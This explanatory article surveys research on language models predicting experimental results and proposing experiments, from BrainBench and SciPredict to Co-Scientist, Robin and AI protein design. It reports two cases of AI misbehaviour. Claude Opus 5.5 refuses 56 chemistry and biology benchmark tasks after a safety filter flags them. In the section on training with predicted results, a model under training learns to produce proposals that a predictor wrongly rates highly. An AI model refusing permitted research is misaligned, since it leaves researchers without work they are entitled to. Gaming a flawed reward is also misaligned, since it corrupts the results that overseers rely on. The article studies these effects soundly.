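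Results in the laboratory sciences have been harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on physics, biology and chemistry papers that appeared after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment's set-up and what the researchers measured, and the task is to predict what they found. Some questions offer three or four options, and others require a written answer or a number, which must fall within a range that experts chose. Fifteen models without web access scored between 14% and 26%, and specialists in the relevant subfields scored about 20%.

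Machine learning suits this kind of test because a computer can run every experiment. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions, then run them. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, suggested training another model and averaging its outputs with the original's, which cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. The team asked five models to predict the new score from the existing code, its score, the idea and the proposed code change. After discarding failed runs and unusable predictions, they had 269 ideas to analyse.

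Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). The weakest model, the open-weight Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69% but had an R² of only 0.13.

| Study | What the model predicts | Sample | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Which of two abstracts is real | 200 abstracts | 63.4% | 81.4% on average |
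| Ashokkumar and colleagues | The size of a treatment effect | 469 effects | Similar to GPT-4 when pooled | Strong correlation with real effects |
| Sehwag and colleagues | The result of a laboratory experiment | 405 questions | About 20% | 14% to 26% |
| Bansal and colleagues | The change in a program's score | 269 ideas | Not tested | R² up to 0.49, direction right up to 82% |

### Why the scores differ so much

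Much of the difference between the scores in the table comes from the format of the tests, so the table doesn't show that AI understands neuroscience and not chemistry. Someone who knew the answer to 63% of the BrainBench items and tossed a coin for the rest would score about as well as the models did. To match the neuroscientists, they would need to know 27%. Guessing helps much less in the harder test. If each multiple-choice question had one right answer, someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank would score between 10% and 13%, not far below the weakest model.

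Sehwag and colleagues tested the effect of format by removing the options from their multiple-choice questions and asking for an answer in words. Accuracy fell for nearly every model, and questions that asked for a number were generally the hardest. A scientist planning an experiment doesn't normally have a list of four possible results that is guaranteed to include the correct one, so the scores on open questions are closer to what a laboratory could expect.

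BrainBench is also built from published abstracts. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and they tend to choose background sentences that lead up to it. A model that has learned how neuroscience papers usually go can use those hints even if it couldn't predict the result from the methods alone. The benchmark result is still informative, because the neuroscientists saw the same hints and used them less well, but it is weak evidence of how well models would predict experiments that nobody has written up yet.

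Prediction accuracy also depends on the field. The specialists answered 26% of the physics questions correctly but only 9% of the chemistry ones, and chemistry was usually the hardest subject for the models as well. Survey experiments may be unusually easy for a language model because the treatment is often text and the outcome is what people say in response, which resembles its training data. Even within a field, performance varies widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for programs that detect toxic comments and 0.39 for programs that identify dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81 across tasks.

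Economics experiments are somewhere between surveys and laboratory work, since they often measure what people do. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast 889 treatment effects from studies whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training had ended. Among the effects that could be put on a common scale, half of the best model's forecasts were within 0.054 standard deviations of the measured effect. This was substantially better than always predicting no effect or the average effect from other papers.

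However, many treatment effects in economics are only around a tenth of a standard deviation, so the median error of 0.054 can be about half the effect. Most of the forecasts were close, but a few were far off. The mean squared error was 0.0218, and its square root, 0.148, is nearly three times the median error because it gives large misses more weight.

### The newest models and the wet laboratory

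Scale AI's physics, biology and chemistry test, *SciPredict*, included no models newer than December 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro leads its leaderboard at 25.3%. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), in which Tu, Liu and colleagues gave models descriptions of real experiments and asked them to rank the results from lowest to highest. In one task, models ranked 13 versions of a copper-catalysed reaction by how much product each yielded. The versions differed only in one additive. The models could search the web, install software and run simulations for up to eight hours, but the rules forbade looking up the answers.

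On 100 tasks based on recent papers, the best average rank correlation was 0.478, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. In a typical run, the model put 64% of pairs in the right order. This is well below the 81% on BrainBench, which is also a two-way choice, even though the models are about three years newer. But the researchers had left out easy comparisons, such as those where the result rises with the dose, and had chosen most of the tasks partly for their difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 got the top score, but it refused 56 of the tasks because its safety filter flagged them as biological risks.

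The team then added 16 tasks based on unpublished laboratory results. Twelve of the thirteen set-ups still did significantly better than random, which is strong evidence that models can predict some results they could not have read. Their accuracy depended heavily on the quantity being predicted. Every set-up ranked ten battery electrolytes very accurately by electrical conductivity, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. When the set-ups ranked eight electrolytes by the range of voltages each could withstand, the correlations ran from −0.55 to 0.07. Conductivity depends a great deal on well-documented properties such as the solvent's viscosity, so it was probably easier to work out from textbooks.

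GPT-6 Astra scored no better at its highest effort setting than at its medium one, though it took almost five times as long. In the machine learning study, by contrast, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. A model can learn a lot about what a program will do by thinking through the code. In chemistry, Tu and colleagues found that models often calculated a quantity they could simulate, even though it had little bearing on what the laboratory measured.

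The models' rankings also matched one another more closely than they matched the measurements, with an average correlation of 0.52 between two models and 0.33 between a model and the measurements. The rankings seem to reflect the same simple assumptions, such as that more of some property always gives a better result. Because the models tend to make the same mistakes, averaging their answers would remove less error than if their mistakes were independent.

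### Knowing which predictions to trust

How useful a predictor that is right 20% of the time is depends on whether anyone can tell which predictions are right. Sehwag and colleagues asked specialists and models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The specialists' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no more informative.

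This difference matters more than the similar averages. A laboratory could reasonably rely on a specialist's most confident predictions for low-stakes decisions and run experiments for the rest, but it could not trust any group of the models' predictions. Even with specialists, it would not skip many experiments. If they were right about 20% of the time overall and at least 5% of the time at every rating, at most a fifth of the questions can have received the top rating.

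The models were also more accurate on questions that the specialists rated as predictable, so a specialist could tell which of a model's answers were more likely to be right, even though the model could not.

Language models are not always poorly calibrated. On BrainBench, they were right more often when they scored one abstract as much more improbable than the other, as were human experts when they felt confident. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this to combine the answers of people and models in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Adding a person to any group of models improved its accuracy, even though the person was less accurate than the models alone, because different items were difficult for people and models. Adding a person no longer reliably helped when the researchers ignored confidence. Steve Bickley of Queensland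 University of Technology notes that the best forecasts in the social science study also came from combining people with GPT-4.

Newer models still have trouble stating accurate probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested them on hypotheses about which genes a drug affects, which genes cancer cells need, and which genetic variants go with which traits. Each model saw up to 16 related experimental results and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four. But overall, its probabilities and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were no better than answering "50%" every time.

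The measure here is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting true as 1 and false as 0. It has a useful property. If a hypothesis has a real probability q of being true and a model states p, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q. If the real probability is 70%, forecasting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while forecasting 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, because a forecaster does best by stating its actual probability.

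Igoe and colleagues used rules of this kind to train a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always answering "50%". It also ranked hypotheses better than Claude Opus 5. Calibrated probabilities are useful for deciding what to believe, and a system also needs them to choose the most informative experiment.

The comparison is a little unfair to the untrained models. Half of the hypotheses in the test were true, but the proportions in the original data were uneven. The untrained models' probabilities were too low, which might be sensible for drugs and genes picked at random. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

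When the researchers trained the model on two of the three areas and tested it on the third, its confidence stayed calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. General caution seems to transfer to a new area, but knowledge of that area has to come from another source, which here was training on 96,000 hypotheses whose results were already known. This required no new experiments, but most fields don't have a comparable archive.

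Predicted sizes need similar care. GPT-4's predicted effects in the social science study were about twice as large as the real ones, which a researcher could correct by halving them. Bansal and colleagues report the opposite problem, that every model underestimated large changes. For each unit of real change, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions rose by only 0.61. But when a forecaster has incomplete information, its predictions should vary less than the outcomes do. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, this slope equals R². Here R² was only 0.49, so the predictions varied slightly too much. For each unit of predicted change, the average real change was about 0.8 (0.49 divided by 0.61).

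### What a filter is worth

Even an imperfect ranking can save a great deal of work if ideas are easy to generate and experiments are expensive. Bansal and colleagues give a simple formula for the benefit. If predictions and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, an idea whose prediction is z standard deviations above the mean has an expected outcome r × z standard deviations above the mean.

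In a pool of n ideas, let m be how far the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution usually lies above the mean. The best idea's outcome is m standard deviations above average. The highest prediction is also m standard deviations above average, so the idea it belongs to has an expected outcome of r × m. The share of the best idea's gain that the top-ranked idea achieves is therefore:

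(r × m) / m = r = √R²

With an R² of 0.49, this is 70%. Kimi K3, with an R² of 0.13, would still get 36%.

For 100 ideas, m is about 2.5, so the top-ranked idea would be about 1.75 standard deviations better than average. Someone without a predictor would have to test about 15 randomly chosen ideas to find one that good. If the laboratory tested the ten highest-ranked ideas and kept the best, it would get roughly 95% of the possible gain with a tenth of the experiments. This is a strong reason to filter ideas by prediction well before predictions are good enough to replace tests.

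The formula measures gains relative to the average idea, and the average idea may do harm. If the average idea lowers a score by one standard deviation and the best idea is 2.5 standard deviations above that average, the top-ranked idea improves the score by only 0.75 standard deviations.

The choice of ideas probably also made prediction easier. In half of the cases, the researchers had asked for ideas that would make the program worse, to get a balanced set of outcomes. A researcher choosing among ideas that are all meant to help has to make finer distinctions. If the variance of the outcomes were a quarter lower and the prediction errors stayed the same size, R² would fall from 0.49 to 0.32, and the top-ranked idea would achieve 57% of the best idea's gain.

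The assumption most likely to fail is that predictions work as well for exceptional ideas as for ordinary ones. In the machine learning study, most changes were close to zero and a few were larger than three standard deviations, so they were not normally distributed. In science, the extremes may be even rarer and worth far more. A model can have a high R² because it ranks ordinary results well, and still miss a result that would change the field.

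Surprising results are, almost by definition, the ones that informed people and models did not expect. Suppose that one idea in a thousand would be a breakthrough, but the model cannot distinguish it from the others and ranks it at random. A laboratory that tests the top ten has a 1% chance of trying it, the same as if it had chosen ten ideas blindly. If the breakthrough contradicts accepted theory, the model will probably rank it near the bottom, and filtering ideas this way is then worse than choosing at random. The time-sliced tests reward ideas that scientists were about to have anyway, and a filter trained on past results similarly favors ideas with expected results.

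A prediction also covers only the outcome someone chose to ask about. A perfect forecast of sildenafil's effect on heart disease would have saved the cost of a trial, but researchers would have lost the chance to notice the side effect that led to the drug's use for erectile dysfunction. A sensible laboratory might therefore reserve some of its budget for ideas that the predictions rule out, though nobody knows how much.

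### Training on predicted results

Researchers have begun to use predicted results in place of most real ones when they train AI to do research. The predictions first require some real results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports on more than 2,600 machine learning experiments. Showing a model records of earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the outcomes of new experiments by 0.27. When a research program could run only a fixed number of experiments, choosing them using those predictions increased the best gain it found by 15.8%. Adding records could help more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning.

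Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, went further. They wanted to train a model to propose better ways of building language models, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. The natural reward is the real improvement from each proposal. But the team estimated that running about 25,600 proposals would take over a million hours on expensive chips and cost more than $16 million. They let another model, GPT-6 Sol, predict the improvement instead:

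1. The team runs 100 real experiments and gives GPT-6 Sol the results.
2. The model in training, Qwen3.8-27B, writes many proposals.
3. GPT-6 Sol predicts how much each would help, and the training rewards the proposals with the best predictions.
4. At three points, the team runs some of the current proposals that GPT-6 Sol rates most highly, and adds the real results to its records.

The whole process used 200 real experiments. The team then ran the trained model's proposals to test them. For ordinary language models that write one word after another, its proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6 Sol's proposals. The untrained Qwen model's proposals increased the error. The trained model also did well on a family of language models that the team had left out of its training.

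The trained model did better than GPT-6 Sol with 300 real results in only 52% of the test situations, so its higher average came from some much larger improvements. About 39% of its proposals made things worse, compared with 30% for GPT-6 Sol. It seems to have learned to take bigger risks that paid off on average. Collecting its training data cost a third less than running 300 real experiments, but training brought the total to $56,100, compared with $60,000 for the experiments. The team could not afford to train a version entirely on real results, so nobody knows how much better that would have been.

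The experiment also shows that a predictor can become less accurate when it stops receiving results. In one version, the team never updated GPT-6 Sol's records after the first 100 experiments. Early in training, GPT-6 Sol identified the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, which is worse than chance, compared with 61% when the team updated its records regularly.

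The predictions got worse because training changed the proposals. Reinforcement learning rewards proposals that the predictor rates highly, including those it overrates. GPT-6 Sol wrongly predicted that one change to a training method would help a small model called NanoChat. When no new results were added to the records, proposals of that kind grew from 30% to 79% of all NanoChat proposals. In the version with updates, the team tried the change, found that it did harm, and added the result to the records. The share of such proposals then fell to 8%. A filter that works well on a fixed list of ideas can therefore fail when another system learns to write ideas that the filter rates highly, and the √R² formula then no longer applies.

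The choice of experiments also mattered. With the same total of 200 checks, testing the proposals that the predictor rated highest led to an average gain of 17.1, compared with 10.8 for proposals chosen at random. The most useful results were those most likely to expose an error that the training was about to reinforce.

A predictor also needs failures in its training data. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a machine learning program will output. Its training data deliberately includes failed runs because, according to the paper, a predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where it would be most useful. Scientific journals mostly report successful experiments, because researchers seldom publish failed ones. A system trained only on published papers therefore lacks much of the data it would need to predict failure, and adding more papers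 of the same kind will not supply it.

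## Systems that propose experiments for people to run

Lin and colleagues kept their predictor useful by continuing to run a few real experiments, chosen to expose its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues want research in general to work somewhat like this, with their Scientist AI suggesting experiments and people running them. The Scientist AI is still a proposal, but several other systems already suggest drugs, mechanisms or molecules that people then test.

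### The Scientist AI research loop

The Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. In research, they would work in a loop:

1. The system gives each theory a probability, based on the data so far.
2. It predicts what each theory implies for the results of possible experiments, and suggests experiments that should distinguish well between the theories.
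3. People decide which of these to run, and run them.
4. The system adds the results to its data and updates the probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that proposes experiments for people to run would make reinforcement learning agents unnecessary for scientific discovery. The system only has to estimate probabilities, and a short separate program can use them to compare experiments. However, choosing experiments gives the system some influence over what people do, which might make it slightly agentic.

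Their paper contains no equations, but the second step has a standard formula, which the statistician Dennis Lindley introduced in 1956. Expected information gain is how much we should expect an experiment to reduce our uncertainty about which theory is true:

I(T;Y|e) = H(T) − E[H(T|Y,e)]

- **T** is the true theory, which we don't know.
- **e** is the experiment we are considering, and **Y** is its result.
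- **H(T)** is our uncertainty about the theory before the experiment, measured in bits. If the theories have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Two equally likely theories give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0.
- **H(T|Y,e)** is the uncertainty that remains once we have seen a particular result.
- **E** is the average over the possible results, weighted by how likely we think each one is.

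Suppose that theories A and B are equally likely, and we can afford one of two experiments. Each experiment either succeeds or fails.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if A is true | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of success if B is true | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Probability of A after a success | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of A after a failure | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Uncertainty before | 1 bit | 1 bit |
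| Average uncertainty after | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |

One result from the first experiment moves the odds from even to 9 to 1. We would have to repeat the second experiment about 25 times on average to move the odds as far, stopping once one kind of result outnumbered the other by six.

Both experiments have a 50% chance of success overall, so their results are equally hard to predict. The first is more informative because the two theories strongly predict different results. If success had a 50% chance under both theories, the result would be just as hard to predict but would not help us tell which theory is true.

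The calculation depends on accurate predictions. If a system estimates that the theories predict 0.9 and 0.1 when they really predict 0.6 and 0.4, it will choose a weak experiment and then draw too strong a conclusion from it. Many current language models are poorly calibrated, which would harm both the choice of experiment and the interpretation of its result.

The formula also ignores the time and money each experiment takes. If the first experiment is a three-year trial and the second takes an afternoon, 25 afternoons are the better choice. The formula gives no extra weight to important questions either, so a bit of information about a minor detail counts as much as a bit about whether a drug works. People would have to supply those judgments or write them into the program that compares the experiments.

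### When the true theory is missing

Bayesian updating divides belief among the theories on the list. If the true theory isn't on it, the system can become very confident in a false one.

Suppose A and B are both wrong, and the first experiment really succeeds half the time. If we run it 100 times, the numbers of successes and failures will typically differ by about eight. Each extra success multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, so 54 successes and 46 failures would put the odds at 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1. With 46 successes, the odds would favour B by the same amount. Either way, the system would have almost no uncertainty left, so the formula would assign almost no value to any further experiment on the question.

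A simple check would catch this mistake. The system needs to test whether its leading theory predicts the data well, in addition to whether it beats its rivals. Theory A predicts about 90 successes in 100 runs, so 54 would be very unlikely if it were true. The system could also reserve a small probability for other explanations. If it had given a 1% chance to the idea that success is a coin toss, that idea would easily have become the most probable explanation, though somebody would have had to think of it first.

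The missing theory also affects which experiments the system suggests. Suppose A and B both predict a 90% chance of success for a third experiment, while the true theory predicts 10%. Because A and B agree, the experiment's expected information gain is zero, so the system would never suggest it, even though it is the experiment most likely to show that both are wrong. Scientists have the same blind spot, but they may still run such an experiment because they disagree with one another or have an unrelated reason to run it.

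The world model in Bengio and colleagues' plan is meant to reduce this problem by generating new theories instead of choosing from a fixed list. This helps only if one of those theories is right or close to it. The idea generator in the Stanford study soon began to repeat itself, so a system that produces many theories may still miss the right one.

### How much of the loop exists

Nobody seems to have built a general system that keeps track of rival theories across a science and proposes the most informative experiments for people to run, but several of the parts exist separately. Theorizer writes scientific laws from collections of papers, and Igoe and colleagues trained a fairly small model to give calibrated probabilities for biological hypotheses. Statisticians have long used expected information gain to choose experiments when there are a few precise theories to compare.

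The remaining difficulty is mostly scale. There are far too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, because their training objective has a single best solution. They may be right, but we can't infer from this how close a system of affordable size would get to the correct probabilities.

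The best-known working systems, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, use tournaments to find the most promising idea rather than calculating which experiment would be most informative. This makes sense for finding drugs, because a drug company may want a test that is almost certain to succeed, even though such a test has little expected information gain. The disadvantage is that the most promising ideas can all depend on the same untested assumption.

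### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist's agents draft, criticise, debate and rewrite hypotheses in repeated rounds. Each hypothesis has a rating that rises when it wins a debate and falls when it loses, much like a chess player's. A high rating means that the model judging the debates usually picked that hypothesis over others, which is weak evidence that it is true.

The version in the May 2026 *Nature* paper used Gemini 2.0, according to Nature Asia, so it is well behind the best models of late 2026. It could search databases of drugs and proteins and use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

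Co-Scientist wrote its suggestions for acute myeloid leukemia in the style of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Google Cloud's *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026) describes how oncologists reviewed the proposals and selected some for testing. The researchers then tested these candidates on four leukemia cell lines, with one non-cancerous line as a control. Thakur's *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (2026) reports that the response varied considerably. For example, a compound called KIRA6 was most active against one leukemia line, KG-1a, and less active against two others.

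These tests were prospective, but they evaluated Co-Scientist and the oncologists together. To learn what Co-Scientist added, we would need to know how often the same tests would support drugs that the oncologists had picked without it. Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish, so those drugs might have done well too.

Stanford researchers asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic modifiers in liver fibrosis, the buildup of scar tissue after long-term injury. These modifiers change how genes behave without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist proposed three of them as targets, along with existing drugs that act on them. The researchers tested 25 drugs in all on liver organoids, which are small three-dimensional cultures of human cells. Two of the three drugs that Co-Scientist recommended significantly reduced scarring.

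Two out of three is encouraging but, as with Watson's ALS proteins, nobody knows how many other candidates would have passed. If one plausible drug in ten would pass, choosing three at random would yield at least two successes about 3% of the time. If one in three would, it would happen about 26% of the time. Organoids also reproduce only some features of a liver, and a drug that reduces scarring in them might be ineffective or harmful in patients.

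### The bacterial DNA result

Co-Scientist's most publicised result required no new experiment. Researchers at Imperial College London had been studying pieces of bacterial DNA that spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. These pieces make their own protein shells but need a phage's tail to get into a new cell. A phage usually infects only a few kinds of bacteria, yet the same pieces of DNA turn up in many species. The Imperial team had found that this happens because the shells can pick up tails from many phages, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

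Before publishing the mechanism they had found, the team gave Co-Scientist the question and some background. Its leading hypothesis was the same mechanism. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* contrasts this with the years the scientists needed. The comparison is unfair to the scientists, because their years included the laboratory work that showed the answer was right, while Co-Scientist only had to propose it.

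There is also a dispute about how much was left to discover. *New Scientist* pointed out in March 2025 that Co-Scientist had access to a 2023 paper in which the Imperial group reported that these pieces of DNA spread by taking phage tails. In 2023 the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later found that it could also use tails from outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer partly because it overlooked the limit the researchers had assumed.

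José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together. Critics can reasonably say that a reader who had just been given the 2023 paper had only a small step left to take. But the researchers who wrote that paper took that step only after further experiments.

This is almost exactly what Swanson meant by undiscovered public knowledge. It is good evidence that a language model can join published findings, but weak evidence that it can solve a problem whose main clue is missing from the literature. The researchers also chose a question they knew had an answer, and gave Co-Scientist the relevant background. In ordinary research, nobody knows whether the answer is already in the literature or which papers contain it.

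### FutureHouse's Robin

Robin went further than Co-Scientist by analysing the results of the experiments it suggested and using those results to suggest new ones. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 alongside the Co-Scientist paper.

They gave Robin little more than the name of the disease. The first round went as follows:

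1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a way to study it in cells.
2. A language model compared these in pairs. The winner was to help cells in the retina perform phagocytosis, in which they swallow and break down waste.
3. Robin reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might increase phagocytosis. It wrote a report on each, and the language model ranked them.
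4. The researchers tested the top five. They used fluorescent beads as the waste, because these were easier to obtain than the fragments of light-sensitive cells that Robin had suggested.
5. Robin analysed the measurements. Y-27632, which inhibits an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis.

Robin then suggested measuring which genes Y-27632 had switched on or off. The researchers did this, and Robin's analysis showed a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. Robin also proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. Thakur names two that Robin picked out as candidates, ripasudil and KL001. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, to treat glaucoma.

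By these counts, one of five drugs stood out in the first round and two of ten in the second. The counts don't support a precise hit rate, because the methods section lists doses for 20 treatments, five more than the two rounds include. Ghareeb and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The connection between ROCK inhibitors and this disease fits the ABC model closely. One paper that Robin found reported that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors. Other papers reported that phagocytosis is impaired in macular degeneration. Scientists had also proposed ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the retina. As far as Ghareeb and colleagues know, nobody had proposed using the drugs' effect on phagocytosis to treat the dry form.

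Some people online called the idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, who helped lead the work, welcomes this reaction as a sign that people find the idea believable. His team agreed that it was not a "move 37", a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. That seems fair, since the first experiment confirmed something already reported about Y-27632, and the second found a similar effect from a drug of the same kind. The proposal to use these drugs for dry macular degeneration is new, but nobody has yet tested it in patients.

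Ghareeb and colleagues point to older cases to argue that such proposals are worth looking for. Scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010 but took another ten years to discover that it might also protect hearing, an effect its known mechanism explains. Ghareeb's team think a system that connects existing findings could shorten such delays. However, that discovery came from a large drug screen. It is much easier to see which facts mattered once the answer is known, and a reader in 2010 would have faced thousands of equally reasonable suggestions.

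### What the feedback added

Robin is a useful but inconclusive test of whether getting results back improves a system's ideas. Ripasudil, which Robin proposed after seeing the first results, did better than Y-27632. But the researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, the highest doses they found in the literature, and the higher concentration could explain some or all of the difference. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

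The size of the effect is also uncertain. In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, compared with 1.75-fold in a human analysis of the same experiment. The person also subtracted background fluorescence, but there was very little to subtract, so this does not obviously explain the gap. Both analyses support an effect, but a company deciding whether to pay for the next study would want to know which figure to believe.

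For complicated data, Robin can run the same analysis ten times and check whether the results agree. This protects against occasional errors, but all ten runs use the same model and may make the same poor choice. The analysis program also depended heavily on instructions written by specialists. Feedback improves a system's hypotheses only if the system interprets the results correctly, and in this case a person had to check the interpretation.

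All of Robin's drug candidates depended on the assumption that more phagocytosis would help patients. If that is wrong, ripasudil and Y-27632 will probably both fail, however well they performed in the cell tests. Testing more drugs in the same assay would show which ones increase phagocytosis, but not whether increasing it prevents blindness. A system that chose experiments by expected information gain, and included "phagocytosis matters" and "phagocytosis doesn't matter" as rival theories, would have given testing this assumption a higher priority.

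FutureHouse has since strengthened the cell evidence. In an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2026), Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues write that the *Nature* paper includes validation in primary human cells, which come directly from donors. The first experiments used a cell line that laboratories grow indefinitely. Thakur adds that *ABCA1* also became more active in cells treated with ripasudil, so the effect was not limited to Y-27632. Ripasudil still needs further preclinical work and clinical trials.

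Robin needed little autonomy to do this. The team first built it as an agent that could choose which tool to use next, but it almost always used the tools in the same order. So they replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of steps, which was more reliable. Robin's data-analysis program still made choices as it worked, but people picked the disease, ran the experiments and decided when to stop. For this kind of project, most of the value seems to have come from the models' knowledge and reading comprehension, and little from their freedom to choose the next step.

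Human judgment also shaped how a language model ranked Robin's ideas. Specialists compared pairs of proposed drugs, and the team used their choices to write the model's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten candidates were also in the specialists' top ten. When given the same pair again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time and the specialists 61%. The model therefore imitated expert taste consistently and at low cost, but the Stanford execution study found that expert taste is not a very good guide to which ideas will work.

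### GPT-6 and protein design

A protein design is a much narrower proposal than a hypothesis about a disease. It specifies a molecule, and a laboratory tests whether that molecule attaches to its target. Because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs together, this is one of the few areas where machine proposals have a meaningful hit rate.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five human proteins. It reasoned about how two proteins might fit together and wrote ordinary code to explore shapes that would allow this, with no specialised biology model to help create them. The company Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

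Specialised models did much of the remaining design and screening. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, explains that SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein chain, to make the chain fold into the intended shape. Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 then predicted which designs were most likely to work, and the laboratory tested only those that passed. The 10.9% is therefore the hit rate of the combined system after filtering, and GPT-6.2 alone might have done considerably worse.

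The hits were also unevenly spread across the five targets, so the average hit rate is a poor guide to how a new target would turn out. Of the 35 hits, 18 bound IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one bound TrkA, which responds to nerve growth factor. If OpenAI divided the designs equally among the targets, the hit rate was about 28% for IL-17A and under 2% for TrkA.

The model did much better when it started from a protein that already worked.

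| What GPT-6 models designed | Tested | Bound the target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Altered fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

Nanobodies are small antibody fragments. A redesign can succeed by leaving the important parts mostly unchanged, while a random small protein would almost never bind a chosen target. So a 70% success rate for redesigned nanobodies is not necessarily more impressive than 10.9% for entirely new proteins.

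The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing protein shapes. The two figures come from tests with different targets and filters, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-6.2 has overtaken specialised tools at this task. GPT-6.2 is also much worse than specialised tools at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 on average, and ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

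A general model can also run the specialised programs instead of doing the design work itself. Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, written instructions on how to run a design project, then let them work for 24 to 48 hours without human help on any design decision. The models researched each target, chose where the designs should bind to it, and installed and ran open-source design programs. Two outside laboratories made and tested every design exactly as they received it. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, and the models found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

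Among the designs that Claude ranked first, 49% bound. Its ranking nearly doubled the hit rate before the laboratory had measured anything. Adaptyv Bio, which tested the designs, reports that Claude's hit rates were higher than those in all of Adaptyv's own design competitions, one of which had attracted hundreds of expert designers. This result is hard to dismiss as luck, but it doesn't establish that Claude is the better designer, because the targets varied and design programs improve quickly.

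Claude acted as an agent on a computer for up to two days without receiving any laboratory results. It could do well without them because the specialised programs had learned from a huge archive of protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. The programs themselves are non-agentic, since they take a shape or a sequence and return a prediction. When a field has that much relevant data, a system that only predicts can take over a large part of the early testing.

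Binding is an early step, though. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and has not published how tightly its proteins bind, whether they block or activate their targets, or whether they are toxic. There is no comparable archive for most of those questions, or for whether a new drug will help a patient. People will have to keep running experiments to answer them, or build machines to do it.

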